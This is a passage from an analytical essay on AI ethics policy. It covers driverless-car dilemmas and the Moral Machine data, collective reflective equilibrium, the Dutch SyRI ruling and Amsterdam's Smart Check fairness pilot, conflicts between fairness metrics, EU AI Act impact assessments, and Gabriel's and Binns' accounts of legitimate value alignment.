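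The commission also admits that it couldn't agree about emergencies in which several people are already in danger and the only question is how many to save. Saving as many as possible seemed reasonable, but the commission called for further study. The Moral Machine team would consult the public in just this kind of case.

The commission could only make recommendations. Bird & Bird's *Ethics Committee of German Federal Ministry of Transport and Infrastructure publishes guidance* (2017) notes that an amended Road Traffic Act took effect on 21 June 2017, one day after the commission's report came out. Legislators must therefore have settled the Act's text before the final rules were public. The cabinet then adopted an action plan to implement the commission's results, according to Traffic Technology Today. Germany later drafted what Paulo and colleagues call the first comprehensive law on self-driving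 cars, but in 2024 they still found the law's regulation of moral dilemmas ambiguous. The Moral Machine's published results can't have influenced the commission's rules, because they appeared more than a year after the rules did.

### Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice

Savulescu and colleagues argue that neither surveys nor ethicists should dictate policy. Surveys can record prejudice, and ethicists disagree with each other. A government that ignored the public would also replace "the tyranny of the majority with the tyranny of the unusual few", because ethicists' theories rest partly on the intuitions of a small and unusual group of people.

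They propose a procedure called Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice, or CREP. It adapts Rawls's idea of adjusting principles and judgements until they fit together, and has four steps:

1. **Screen the public's judgements.** Researchers discard answers that depend on mood, on the order of the questions or on irrelevant details of wording. They check that participants understood the issue, had time to reflect and represent the whole population.
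2. **Compare what remains with several ethical theories.** A judgement gains support from each reasonable theory or principle that agrees with it.
3. **Deliberate.** Citizens discuss the issue first, in juries or assemblies where possible. Policymakers then work from those discussions with ethicists, lawyers, technical experts and the people the decision would affect most.
4. **Recommend a policy.** The deliberators drop any judgement that most reasonable theories reject, however popular it is. A popular judgement that several theories support has a strong claim to become policy, though the final decision belongs to the democratic process.

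In ordinary reflective equilibrium, a person revises her principles as well as her judgements. CREP is quicker because it leaves the theories as they are and tests only how well the public's judgement about one issue fits each of them. A utilitarian and a Kantian can't be expected to settle their differences before a car goes on sale, but they may still agree on a rule for it.

Savulescu and colleagues say a government concerned mainly with legitimacy would use principles its own population accepts. They themselves prefer moral theories that have survived decades of criticism by philosophers, while keeping some connection to what the public believes. The choice of theories matters in a worldwide survey because a list that seems natural in Oxford may seem foreign in Jakarta.

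### What people say and what they buy

Savulescu and colleagues also want the screening to correct the stated preferences people report in surveys, using the revealed preferences shown by their behaviour. In one survey, fewer than 45% of pregnant women said they would end the pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, yet over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do so. This gap may be smaller than it looks, because women who would never end a pregnancy have less reason to take the test, so those who receive a diagnosis may differ from those who answered the survey.

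Driverless cars seem to provide another example. In the Moral Machine team's earlier survey, 76% of participants favoured cars that save the most lives. Participants also rated their willingness to buy different cars on a scale from 1 to 100, giving 50 to a car that would protect them and their families and 19 to one that would sacrifice them. They said they would be less likely to buy a driverless car if the government required it to save the most lives.

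Both answers are stated preferences, since nobody in the study bought a car. Awad and colleagues point out that researchers who want to settle the ethics before the cars reach the market can't observe real purchases. The study shows a conflict between what people want as citizens and what they want as customers.

A person can consistently want all cars to minimise deaths and want her own car to put her first. Suppose everyone in a town faces a yearly risk of dying in a crash of 3 in 100,000 if all cars minimise deaths, and 5 in 100,000 if all cars put their own passengers first. A woman who buys the only self-protective car cuts her own risk to 2 in 100,000. If everyone else has a self-protective car and she doesn't, her risk is 6 in 100,000. She is safer with a self-protective car whatever the others do, but everyone is safer if nobody has one than if everybody does. She can sensibly vote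 for a rule that she wouldn't follow voluntarily, much as people vote for taxes that they wouldn't pay voluntarily.

It would therefore be a mistake to adjust the 76% downwards to reflect what people say they would buy, because a legislator choosing a rule for every car needs to know which rule people want all cars to follow. Recording drivers' reactions in a simulator wouldn't reveal the right rule either, because one advantage of a programmed car is that it doesn't have to copy a frightened driver's reflexes.

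What people would buy still matters for predicting the rule's effects. If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, a rule that puts people off buying them could cause more deaths than it prevents. Savulescu and colleagues would respond with incentives or even coercion. The German commission thinks better safety alone can't justify forcing people to use fully automated cars, so it would probably accept a compulsory program more readily than a compulsory purchase.

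### Number of lives, age and sex

Savulescu and colleagues apply their procedure to the Moral Machine data. They accept the data at the first step, partly because the sample is large, but size doesn't make a sample of volunteers representative. They also note that users made similar choices whether they relied on pictures or written descriptions. This rules out one kind of framing effect, but not the kind Bigman and Gray found when they added an option to treat people equally.

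Most participants in Bigman and Gray's studies still preferred to save more people when they could choose equal treatment instead. In the first study, 60.0% wanted to save the larger group, and 81.6% did in the second.

For the second step, Savulescu and colleagues use the philosopher John Taurek's example of a rescuer who can reach only one of two lifeboats, one carrying one person and the other five. A utilitarian, who wants the most well-being overall, saves the five. A contractualist asks what people would choose if they didn't know which of the six they were. Always going to the larger boat gives each of them a 5/6 chance of living, and tossing a coin gives them 1/2, so they would choose the larger boat. Taurek would toss the coin because he thinks each person has an equal claim to a chance. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, Savulescu (2025)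 thinks Harris's egalitarianism also requires a coin toss.

Few people agree with Taurek. Savulescu helped to run a survey of 109 members of the public, in which 107 chose to save five lives rather than one and two wanted to toss a coin. Two theories and a stable public judgement therefore favour saving more lives, and CREP recommends it. Germany could adopt this recommendation only within the limits its constitutional court has set, since a rule that most people and theories support may still violate someone's rights.

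The screening is much less reassuring for age, because the wording of the third option seems to affect which side gets the majority. A careful researcher would want better data before going further.

Even if the judgement passes, moral theories disagree about it. A utilitarian would usually save the young because they have more years ahead of them. Savulescu argues that a contractualist would agree. Someone who didn't know whether she was 20 or 60 would want the hospital to save the 20-year-old, who might live another 60 years, rather than the 60-year-old, who might live another 20. On the Kantian view, people have equal dignity whatever their age. Under Harris's "fair innings" argument, everyone has an equal claim until they reach about 70.

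People's judgements are also subtler than a choice between a child and a pensioner can show. In the survey with the lifeboats, participants tended to favour the patient who would live much longer, but preferred a coin toss when one would live 40 years and the other 41. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that a rule might count only large differences. Such a rule would favour saving a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old, but call for a coin toss between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old.

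They treat age as a matter of how much longer people will live, but the public may also care how long they have already lived. Savulescu later describes a survey about ventilators in which people still favoured the younger patient when both had the same number of years left. If a 35-year-old and a 50-year-old would each gain 20 years, a utilitarian has no reason to prefer either, but someone else could say that the younger patient deserves more life because he has had less so far. A city that adopted the popular rule for utilitarian reasons would then apply it wrongly in such cases.

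The preference for saving women almost disappears when people can choose equal treatment, so it shouldn't survive the first step. Savulescu and colleagues reject it at the second step because they think no reasonable theory supports it. A Kantian can reject sex as a criterion regardless of life expectancy. But their argument needs a repair for utilitarians who count years of life, because women outlive men by several years in most countries, which is a small reason to save women. Ignoring small differences would fix this, but the rule against using sex would then depend on where the city draws the line between small and large.

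### When the theories disagree

Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no "ready recipe" for a widespread judgement that some theories support and others reject, as with age. CREP therefore gives clearer answers on questions such as whether a person's sex should count, where few people needed help, than on those where officials most need guidance.

One suggestion is to give more weight to theories that capture the public's views, but this risks counting public opinion twice. If 70% of people want cars to spare the young, theories that support this view would gain weight because it is popular, and would then count as further support for it.

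Counting theories doesn't work well either. Utilitarians and contractualists favour the young and Kantians don't, so the count is two to one. But the first two rely here on much the same reasoning about years of life, and Savulescu and colleagues cite a study in which choices made behind a veil of ignorance closely matched utilitarian ones. If the two count as one theory, the result is a tie. Adding fair innings, on which a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old have equal claims, then produces a majority against the popular view. Savulescu says that a fuller exercise would include more theories, and that it isn't yet clear how to decide whether a theory or an intuition should give way.

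A better approach is to look for a narrower rule that more of the theories accept. For example, the theories differ on the popular preference for sparing people who cross legally. A utilitarian would ask whether favouring them makes the streets safer. A contractualist could consider who took the risk. A strict egalitarian might object that stepping out on a red light doesn't make someone's life worth less, and a parent might add that toddlers don't understand traffic signals. All four could probably accept that a car shouldn't mount the pavement and kill a bystander to save a jaywalker. The German commission's ban on sacrificing uninvolved people is similar. Agreeing on this rule would leave the deliberators with less to disagree about, though they would still have to argue about choices between two pedestrians on the same crossing, which it doesn't cover.

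Local institutions can also settle policy questions that moral theory leaves open. British health authorities already pay for treatments partly according to the years of healthy life they produce, while the German constitution gives the Kantian objection a legal force it may lack elsewhere. Britain and Germany could apply the same procedure to the same worldwide data and reasonably adopt different rules about age, though this wouldn't settle which rule is morally better.

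### Prejudices that nearly everyone shares

A judgement can be stable, sincere and nearly universal and still be a prejudice. Savulescu and colleagues mention the subordination of women, the supposed superiority of white people and the persecution of heretics, all of which once had wide support. A perfectly representative survey at the time would have recorded that support.

Some preferences in the Moral Machine results are obviously suspect. *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) highlights those for fit and wealthy people and against overweight and homeless people, which officials can easily recognise and reject. Preferences about disability are harder to judge. In research by one of the CREP authors, participants always put people without disabilities first, even when the disability was mild. A utilitarian might agree if disability made people's lives much worse. But disabled people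 often report being satisfied with their lives, and most people, including doctors, are bad at predicting how they would feel if they were disabled. The popular judgement and the utilitarian argument that seems to support it could therefore rest on the same factual mistake. Savulescu and colleagues recommend collecting better evidence about specific disabilities before anyone relies on either.

Theories protect against prejudice only if the theorists don't share it. Aristotle defended slavery, so a panel comparing his philosophy with Athenian opinion would have found that they agreed on it. Savulescu and colleagues include marginalised groups among the possible deliberators. This may be a better safeguard than adding another theory, since slaves could have raised objections that neither the public nor Aristotle would have welcomed.

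Paulo and colleagues suggest another warning sign, a majority that favours itself at the expense of an identifiable minority. In their example, 70% of a population is elderly and votes for cars to save the elderly. By this test, the preference for saving the young in the Moral Machine data looks suspicious, because most of the users who gave their age were in their twenties and thirties. But older users also tended to favour the young, so self-interest is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

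### Evidence, warning or authority

Officials could use worldwide data as evidence that an intuition is widely shared, as a warning that a rule may cause a local backlash, or as a standard that local rules should follow. The arguments for and against the Moral Machine apply very differently to these three uses.

The data have some value as evidence of a shared intuition. Savulescu and colleagues think that agreement between people from different cultures supports an intuition unless it turns out to come from bias. The agreement is impressive for saving people over animals and larger groups over smaller ones. It is less impressive for age, because the answers depend so much on the options. In every case it is weaker than the number of countries suggests, because the site attracted similar people everywhere. Even people who genuinely agree may share a prejudice, so their agreement can only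 be a starting point for the second step of CREP.

A warning of backlash requires much less, because policymakers can plan for the anger of people who hold a preference without believing that the preference is right. The chapter *The Moral Psychology of AI* takes no side on whether policymakers should move towards the public's view or try to change it, but says they need to know what people find acceptable in either case. The Moral Machine can help them decide what to ask. Its users in the Netherlands and Singapore cared more about sparing people who cross legally than those in the United States, Sweden and Britain, so a rule that disadvantages jaywalkers might cause more trouble in the last three.

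Clicks can also mislead policymakers about what would anger the public. Many users' clicks favoured high-status people but their slider answers didn't, so Awad and colleagues infer that these users would probably be unhappy if cars acted on that preference. A manufacturer that favoured executives over homeless people to please the public could provoke the backlash it was trying to avoid. This is a strong practical reason to run the local studies that the team recommends, and to ask people directly what they think of a proposed rule.

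None of the arguments gives worldwide data authority over local rules. Savulescu and colleagues come closest. They say that in a democracy, a policy's agreement with public preferences counts in its favour, because people should have a role in shaping the laws they live under. That reason doesn't give a visitor to the site from São Paulo a say in Munich's traffic laws. A representative survey of Munich would carry more weight, but it would still not replace the debate and mutual justification that The Conversation asks for.

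Suppose Japan's transport ministry were considering adopting the German ban on distinctions by age. The Moral Machine data suggest that the ban might meet less resistance in Japan than in France, because the preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster of countries than in the Southern one. The ministry would have good reason to ask a representative sample of Japanese people, offering equal treatment as an option and letting them explain their answers. If most rejected the ban, the ministry would still have to work out whether their reasons were good.

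## How is an algorithmic policy tested against stated values in practice?

A ministry that bans distinctions by age can check a car's software for them fairly easily, but most values are less definite. "Equality", for example, is too vague to test a fraud model against directly. Engineers, judges and officials have therefore each developed ways of turning a value into a test that a policy can pass or fail.

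### From a value to a requirement

Engineers can use value-sensitive design, a method that makes moral values part of a technology's specification. It combines an analysis of what the values mean with studies of the people involved and of the technology itself. Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2020) explain in *Algorithms and values in justice and security* that values help people judge how far things fall short of an ideal, but often don't specify what to do. A designer therefore translates each value into norms, or rules about how to act, and each norm into requirements that a system can meet or fail.

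Suppose a city wants a benefits-fraud model to respect equal treatment. At least four norms could express that value, and each leads to a different requirement:

| Norm | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Don't judge people by their nationality | The model uses neither nationality nor facts that reveal it, such as postcodes |
| Spread wrongful investigations evenly | It wrongly flags the same share of each whole group, to within two percentage points |
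| Give people with sound applications the same chance of being left alone | It wrongly flags the same share of the sound applications in each group, to within two points |
| Make a flag mean the same for everyone | The same share of flags proves correct in each group, to within two points |

Both steps require interpretation. To choose a norm, the city has to decide what it thinks is wrong with unequal treatment. People who object to officials considering nationality at all will prefer the rule against using it, while those who object to foreigners suffering more groundless home visits will want to compare the results. That comparison requires the city to record nationality, if only for testing.

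To turn the norm into a requirement, the city also has to decide which groups to compare, how large a gap to tolerate and who judges whether an application was sound. The two-point tolerance is invented, but a real requirement needs one because error rates are rarely exactly equal. The choice of groups matters just as much. Amsterdam told reporters that its bias analysis hadn't considered whether applicants had children, according to the Pulitzer Center article. The reporters' own analysis found that the city's model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children.

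A requirement can also fail to capture the value behind it. Hayes and colleagues mention a hypothetical program that predicts whether a robbery will escalate into an assault. It always answers "no", so it is right 95% of the time but useless. Likewise, if 3% of welfare applications are fraudulent, a model that clears every application is 97% accurate but detects no fraud.

Even with a sensible measure of accuracy, people could disagree about why accuracy matters. As Hayes and colleagues point out, a consequentialist would look at the good and bad effects of the system's correct and mistaken results. Someone who thinks in terms of duties would ask whether the police still treat each person as innocent until they have enough proof. A virtue ethicist would ask whether officers can use the system and remain honest and trustworthy. The consequentialist could accept a model that the other two reject.

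### Proportionality and the SyRI judgment

Courts usually test the law that authorises a system rather than the software. When a policy interferes with a basic right, judges in many countries apply a proportionality test, which asks four questions:

1. **Legitimate aim.** Is the policy meant to achieve something that could justify limiting the right?
2. **Suitability.** Can it help to achieve that aim?
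3. **Necessity.** Would a less intrusive policy work as well?
4. **Balance.** Is the benefit great enough to justify the interference?

Dutch judges applied a version of this test to SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), which the national government used to look for benefit and tax fraud. It linked files from tax, benefit, immigration and other agencies, gave people points for warning signs, and produced a "risk report" on those worth investigating. Rarer warning signs carried more points. One example the government gave parliament was a person with several lock-up garages who registered multiple vehicles within a short time. Officials could keep a risk report for two years without telling the person it concerned.

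Several civil society groups sued the state, arguing that SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and won in February 2020. The Hague District Court's judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), covers all four questions but arranges them a little differently.

Both sides agreed that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim. The court was lenient about suitability. The claimants said the SyRI projects had produced no results, but the court said the state didn't have to prove a system's effectiveness in advance, and that SyRI was "not an unsuitable instrument". On necessity, the claimants argued that the government could instead demand better proof when people first applied for benefits. The court thought they hadn't shown that this would deal with enough of the problem. The state had estimated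 welfare fraud at between half a billion and one billion euros, and the claimants hadn't contested the figure.

The court found that SyRI did not strike a fair balance. The law let officials draw on 17 categories of data, and the court found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data that is not eligible". Each agency decided for itself whether a project needed its files, and no independent body reviewed the combined files beforehand. A steering group gave advice, but its members came from agencies with an interest in catching fraud. Above all, the state kept the risk model secret, arguing that people would otherwise adapt their behaviour to it. The court couldn't see how anyone could defend themselves against a report without knowing what had produced it.

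Secrecy also prevented the court from checking for bias. The government had used SyRI only in neighbourhoods it regarded as problem areas, and the claimants argued that the system stigmatised their residents. The court accepted that SyRI might connect fraud with low income or an immigrant background. It found that nobody outside the government could tell whether the safeguards against this were good enough, but it did not find that such bias had occurred.

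The ruling deprived the SyRI provisions of legal force, and according to Privacy First, one of the claimants, the government didn't appeal. But the court didn't prohibit risk profiles, and it suggested that other legal safeguards might have made up for the secrecy.

The court also judged the balance between privacy and fraud prevention without putting the two on a common scale, so it did not have to say how much privacy a million euros of prevented fraud is worth. It asked whether the law gave anyone enough information to conclude that the interference with privacy was proportionate, and found that it did not. This approach works well against a secretive government, but it is less helpful when a government discloses nearly everything and people still disagree about the balance.

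Amsterdam's Smart Check was such a case. The Municipality of Amsterdam called the model proportionate in its register entry, because better predictions would mean fewer unnecessary investigations. The Participation Council called it disproportionate because so few applications were fraudulent. The city was judging necessity by comparing the model with its caseworkers, while the council was judging balance by asking whether the problem was serious enough to justify scoring every applicant. The council's objection has some force. According to Lighthouse Reports, the city's caseworkers flagged about 7% of people. If 3% of applications were fraudulent, as the council said, even caseworkers who caught every fraud would have investigated more people who had not committed fraud than people who had. But investigations can also uncover honest mistakes, which may leave people in debt if nobody corrects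 them.

### When one value gives two answers

The norms in the table above can conflict, and even careful engineering often can't satisfy them all. Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups apply for welfare. In both groups, the model flags 70% of the applications that need investigating, and 70% of its flags are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications that need investigating | 500 | 200 |
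| Correct flags | 350 | 140 |
| Wrong flags | 150 | 60 |
| Sound applications | 500 | 800 |
| Share of sound applications wrongly flagged | 30% | 7.5% |

A flag means the same in both groups, yet a person with a sound application is four times as likely to face investigation if she belongs to group A. The general relationship is

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of sound applications that the model flags. The base rate *p* is the share of applications that need investigating. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of applications needing investigation that the model misses.

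The formula follows from these definitions. The model correctly flags a fraction *p* × (1 − FNR) of all applications. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the fraction of all applications that are wrongly flagged. Dividing by 1 − *p* gives the fraction of sound applications that are wrongly flagged. This is 0.5/0.5 × 0.3/0.7 × 0.7 = 0.3 for group A and 0.2/0.8 × 0.3/0.7 × 0.7 = 0.075 for group B.

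If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and FNR, their false-positive rates must therefore differ, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly. A developer who wants to bring group A's false-positive rate down to 7.5% has to give up either equal PPV or equal FNR. She could keep missing 30% of the true cases in group A, but then about 90% of the flags there would have to be correct, compared with 70% in group B. Or she could keep 70% of the flags correct and miss 82.5% of the true cases in group A. She could also equalise the false-positive rates by wrongly flagging 180 more people in group B, but that would help nobody.

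The published rates for Amsterdam's first model imply that about 47% of the Dutch applications in the data needed investigating, and about 60% of the non-Dutch ones. If the city had adjusted the model so that PPV and FNR for non-Dutch applicants matched those for Dutch applicants, then by the formula it would still have wrongly flagged 43% of the non-Dutch applications that did not need investigating. The actual rate was 44%, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants, so the difference in base rates would by itself produce nearly the whole gap.

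However, those base rates may be biased. If caseworkers had been too quick to label non-Dutch people as worth investigating, the real difference between the groups was smaller than 13 points. Some of the apparent mathematical conflict between two kinds of fairness would then come from past prejudice in the records.

Reducing bias by one definition doesn't always increase it by another, although Lighthouse Reports says it does. A perfect model would cut the gap in false-positive rates between groups A and B from 22.5 points to zero. All its flags would be correct, and it would still flag 500 people in one group and 200 in the other. Better data can therefore narrow one gap without widening the others, but a model that still makes mistakes can't close them all while base rates differ. Amsterdam's correction did involve a trade-off, because it narrowed the gap in wrongful flags but substantially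 widened the gap in how often a flag was wrong.

Amsterdam rejected a standard based on whether flags were correct because it thought this measured the efficiency of the predictions rather than the burden on vulnerable groups. That is a good reason to count wrongful investigations, but the city's measure has a weakness. It divides the number of people wrongly flagged by everyone in the group, including people whose applications did need investigating. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, with 200 sound applications in the first and 900 in the second. If the model wrongly flags 100 people in each, both groups score 10%, which meets the city's standard exactly. But someone with a sound application has a 50% chance of being wrongly investigated in the first group and an 11% chance in the second.

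### What Amsterdam's pilot found

Amsterdam prepared Smart Check more thoroughly than most agencies would. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, including total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city expected it to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

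When the first version proved biased against people with non-Western nationalities, the data scientists reweighted the training data. Among past applications that had needed investigating, they gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less. They did the opposite among applications that had not needed it. This weakened the association between non-Western nationality and problems in the training data. The correction worked in internal tests, where the new version was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed investigating.

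The reweighting corrected only the bias the city had targeted. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. Such biases are hard to detect because each smaller subgroup has fewer people to compare.

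In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model. Its bias reversed, it flagged too many people, and it was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigating. Lighthouse Reports think the threshold was too low. More than half of the applications in the training data had needed investigating, so the model predicted problems far too often. The city could have fixed this fairly easily by raising the threshold, but the low threshold wouldn't explain why the bias changed direction.

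The 22% gap between women and men may be partly due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. It would then have wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. Even if the model treated the sexes identically, a gap at least that wide would appear about one time in seven. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men instead, chance would produce a 22% gap only about one time in 200, so the gap would be much stronger evidence of bias. A pilot of this size can detect large differences between large groups, but it could easily miss the treatment of migrant women that worried de Zwart.

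Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. He and others on the team wanted perhaps another 12 months to improve it. Instead, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later explained that he would have found an algorithm with such bias very difficult to justify. The city estimates it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

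Caseworkers went back to screening the applicants, although the city's tests had found that they were biased too, and more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff. He has a point, because scrapping a biased model does applicants little good if its replacement is just as biased. A city should therefore test its existing practice by the same measures and try to correct the biases it finds. Amsterdam did the testing, but according to Chen it had not systematically tried to correct the biases. Still, Smart Check was supposed to be both fairer and more effective than the caseworkers, and the pilot gave no good evidence that it was either. It therefore had trouble with the suitability part of the proportionality test, before anyone needed to weigh its benefits against applicants'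 rights. A pilot can be a stricter test than a lawsuit, since the SyRI court hadn't required evidence of effectiveness in advance.

### Assessing rights before a system is used

A pilot finds bias only by exposing real people to it. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the fairness researcher Hilde Weerts says people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. A fundamental rights impact assessment is an attempt to anticipate at least some of the harm.

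Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires public bodies and some private firms to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use certain high-risk systems. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect and how it could harm them. They must also explain how staff will oversee the system and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how they will handle complaints. They must then notify the national authority that supervises the market, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment Guide* explains.

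This duty was to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that summer. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and Article 27 is in Section 3. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits.

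The amendments kept the assessment despite pressure to weaken or remove it, according to EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, is worried about a provision that lets organisations refer to a data protection assessment they may already have done. Organisations that rely on it too heavily may consider only risks to personal data. A welfare office could then explain how it encrypts bank statements without checking whether its model sends investigators to single mothers more often than to others.

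The SyRI case shows another way an assessment can become a formality. The state had carried out one data protection assessment for the law as a whole and none for the individual projects. The court wasn't satisfied, especially since there had been only five projects. A general assessment could reveal little about a particular neighbourhood in Rotterdam, whereas assessing each project would at least have required the state to explain whose data the agencies were about to combine and why.

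Even a careful assessment doesn't settle whether a policy should go ahead. Article 27 sets no maximum level of harm, and it requires notice to an authority, not the authority's permission. Amsterdam had already completed a similar Dutch assessment of human rights and algorithms for Smart Check, along with a data protection assessment and several others. De Zwart acknowledged that the city had used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend, but still thought the project "fundamentally a bad idea". Such an assessment can still be useful because it gives a council, a journalist or a court a written claim to compare with what happens later. For example, the city's claim that Smart Check would reduce unnecessary investigations was specific enough for the pilot to contradict it.

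### What the tests take for granted

These methods can uncover a missing legal safeguard, a model that contradicts its owner's promises, or errors that fall more heavily on one group. But comparing errors assumes that the testers know which decisions were wrong. Hayes and colleagues describe a study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac of drug policing in Oakland, California. Arrests were concentrated in poorer, non-white areas, while a national health survey suggested that drug use was spread more evenly. When Lum and Isaac gave the police data to PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will occur, it pointed to areas already overrepresented in that data. An auditor who compared those predictions with later arrests could conclude that the program was accurate, because officers would find more drugs wherever they spent more time looking.

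Amsterdam's tests had a milder version of this problem. An application counted as needing investigation if the city's experts thought it did. Such tests would be more reliable if people judged a random sample of applications without knowing what the model had recommended. This wouldn't correct for experts who were harsher on some groups.

A policy can also wrong people without making unequal errors. In *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020) discuss Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced after seeing a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program. The score may not have changed his sentence. Loomis is white, and the program appears to disadvantage black defendants, so he wasn't a victim of racial bias. Rubel and colleagues think the court still wronged him, because he couldn't find out how the program had assessed him and use that to argue his case.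 Comparing error rates would not reveal this wrong. The SyRI court recognised a similar problem when it asked how people could defend themselves against a secret model.

Their other main example is IMPACT, a system for evaluating teachers in Washington, D.C. The city fired teachers with roughly the lowest 2% of scores in 2010 and the lowest 5% in 2011. Much of a teacher's score depended on pupils' test results, but the American Statistical Association says studies attribute only about 1% to 14% of the variation in such results to teachers. Rubel and colleagues argue that teachers could not reasonably endorse being judged this way, even if errors in the scores fell evenly on all kinds of teachers, because the scores were unreliable, they reflected factors teachers can't control, such as poverty, and people's jobs depended on them.

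Error rates alone don't show whether people could reasonably endorse a policy. Statisticians can test part of that question, such as whether a score is stable from one year to the next, but people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about what is reasonable. De Koning thought the Participation Council had let emotion influence its view of Smart Check, while the council thought the model violated claimants' basic rights. More testing might have changed de Koning's mind about whether the model worked, but it probably wouldn't have changed the council's mind about whether the city should use it.

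Elisabeth IJmker, a member of Amsterdam's elected city council, thought the city had skipped questions such as what counts as bias and when profiling is justified. The council heard about Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to begin, and nobody asked it to vote on the model. By then, officials had chosen a definition of bias and built the tests around it.

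## Who decides which values count?

A vote by Amsterdam's elected council would have given the city's definition of bias more authority, but claimants could still have asked why representatives of people who mostly don't depend on welfare should decide what counts as fair treatment of those who do. Any account of who should decide has to include a reason for the losing side to accept the decision.

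### Fair principles instead of true ones

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives two reasons against trying to find the correct moral theory and build it into an AI system. First, each of the main Western theories either has implications that most people find hard to accept or leaves many cases open. Second, even someone who found the correct theory couldn't rely on evidence and argument to convince everyone else, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about value. Building the theory into a powerful technology anyway would impose it on those who disagreed.

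Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, therefore asks how people who disagree could choose principles fairly. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People hold reasonable but conflicting beliefs about value, and argument alone won't end the conflict.
2. People are free and equal, so nobody may simply impose her beliefs on the rest.
3. So the principles for AI should come from a process that people with different beliefs can regard as fair.

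He considers three such processes. The first is to look for what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principle for different reasons. One person may support human rights because she thinks life is sacred, and another because rights tend to make people better off. Rights against violence have wide support but mostly specify what a system must not do. Rights to food or health care would give designers more guidance, but fewer people agree on them.

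Gabriel is cautious about claims that a consensus on AI already exists. A review of 84 ethics codes found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But companies wrote the largest share of the codes, and Africa and Latin America had little part in them. People who endorse "fairness" may also disagree about whether it covers who gains and who loses. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) adds that such principles can be legitimate only if people first recognise who has a right to speak about them.

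The second process is the veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own position or even their own moral beliefs. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and, he suggests more tentatively, open to human control. They might also insist that it benefit the worst-off most. The third process is voting and public discussion. Unlike a thought experiment, this process can show that people have actually endorsed a principle, and Gabriel thinks their endorsement can make the principle binding in a way that a good argument can't.

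One objection is that step 2 is itself a moral belief. Someone who thinks that scripture should govern everybody, or that the wise should rule, doesn't accept that fairness between opinions comes first. Gabriel's approach can't avoid choosing some values, since it starts from freedom and equality, but it needs much less agreement than a complete moral theory would. Someone who rejects the approach also has to explain why others should live by her doctrine when she won't live by theirs.

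The three processes can give different answers, which is a harder problem. People behind the veil of ignorance might give priority to the worst-off, and real voters might reject that priority by a wide margin. Gabriel suggests combining the processes, but anyone who does so has to decide which one prevails.

### Reasons that everyone could accept

Public reason is the idea that people who exercise power must justify it with reasons that those subject to it could accept, whatever their religion or philosophy. *Why Moral Agreement is Not Enough to Address Algorithmic Structural Bias* (Benton, 2022) describes how Reuben Binns applied this idea to algorithms. Binns starts from a conflict between "decision-makers", who build or use a system, and "decision-subjects", whom it judges. If either side's personal values decide the outcome, the other side loses out. He therefore asks both to argue from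 values they share as citizens of a constitutional democracy.

In a dispute over a welfare model, "the city owes taxpayers accurate payments" would pass this test, but "foreigners don't deserve our help" would fail even if 70% of residents agreed, because a foreign applicant couldn't be expected to accept it. The test also applies to standards of evidence. If a model shows that people with several past addresses are more often overpaid, an applicant might accept that as a reason to check her current address, but not as a reason to search her home.

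Benton replies that shared values can be discriminatory. Public reason rests on liberal norms such as toleration and freedom of conscience, which favour some ways of life over others. People who grow up with these norms may not notice whom the norms harm. Benton's example is a social media post declaring that Allah is the only God and that all others are false. An automated moderator might remove it as intolerant, and later generations might see the removal as discrimination.

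The example is hypothetical, and it doesn't quite show what Benton wants it to. Believing that only one's own religion is true is compatible with letting other people practise theirs. Public reason rules out using the state to enforce a doctrine, so a moderator who removed the post would be misapplying public reason. An example from the 1950s would support Benton better. Many men and women then would have accepted "the husband is the breadwinner" as a reason to pay a family's benefits to him.

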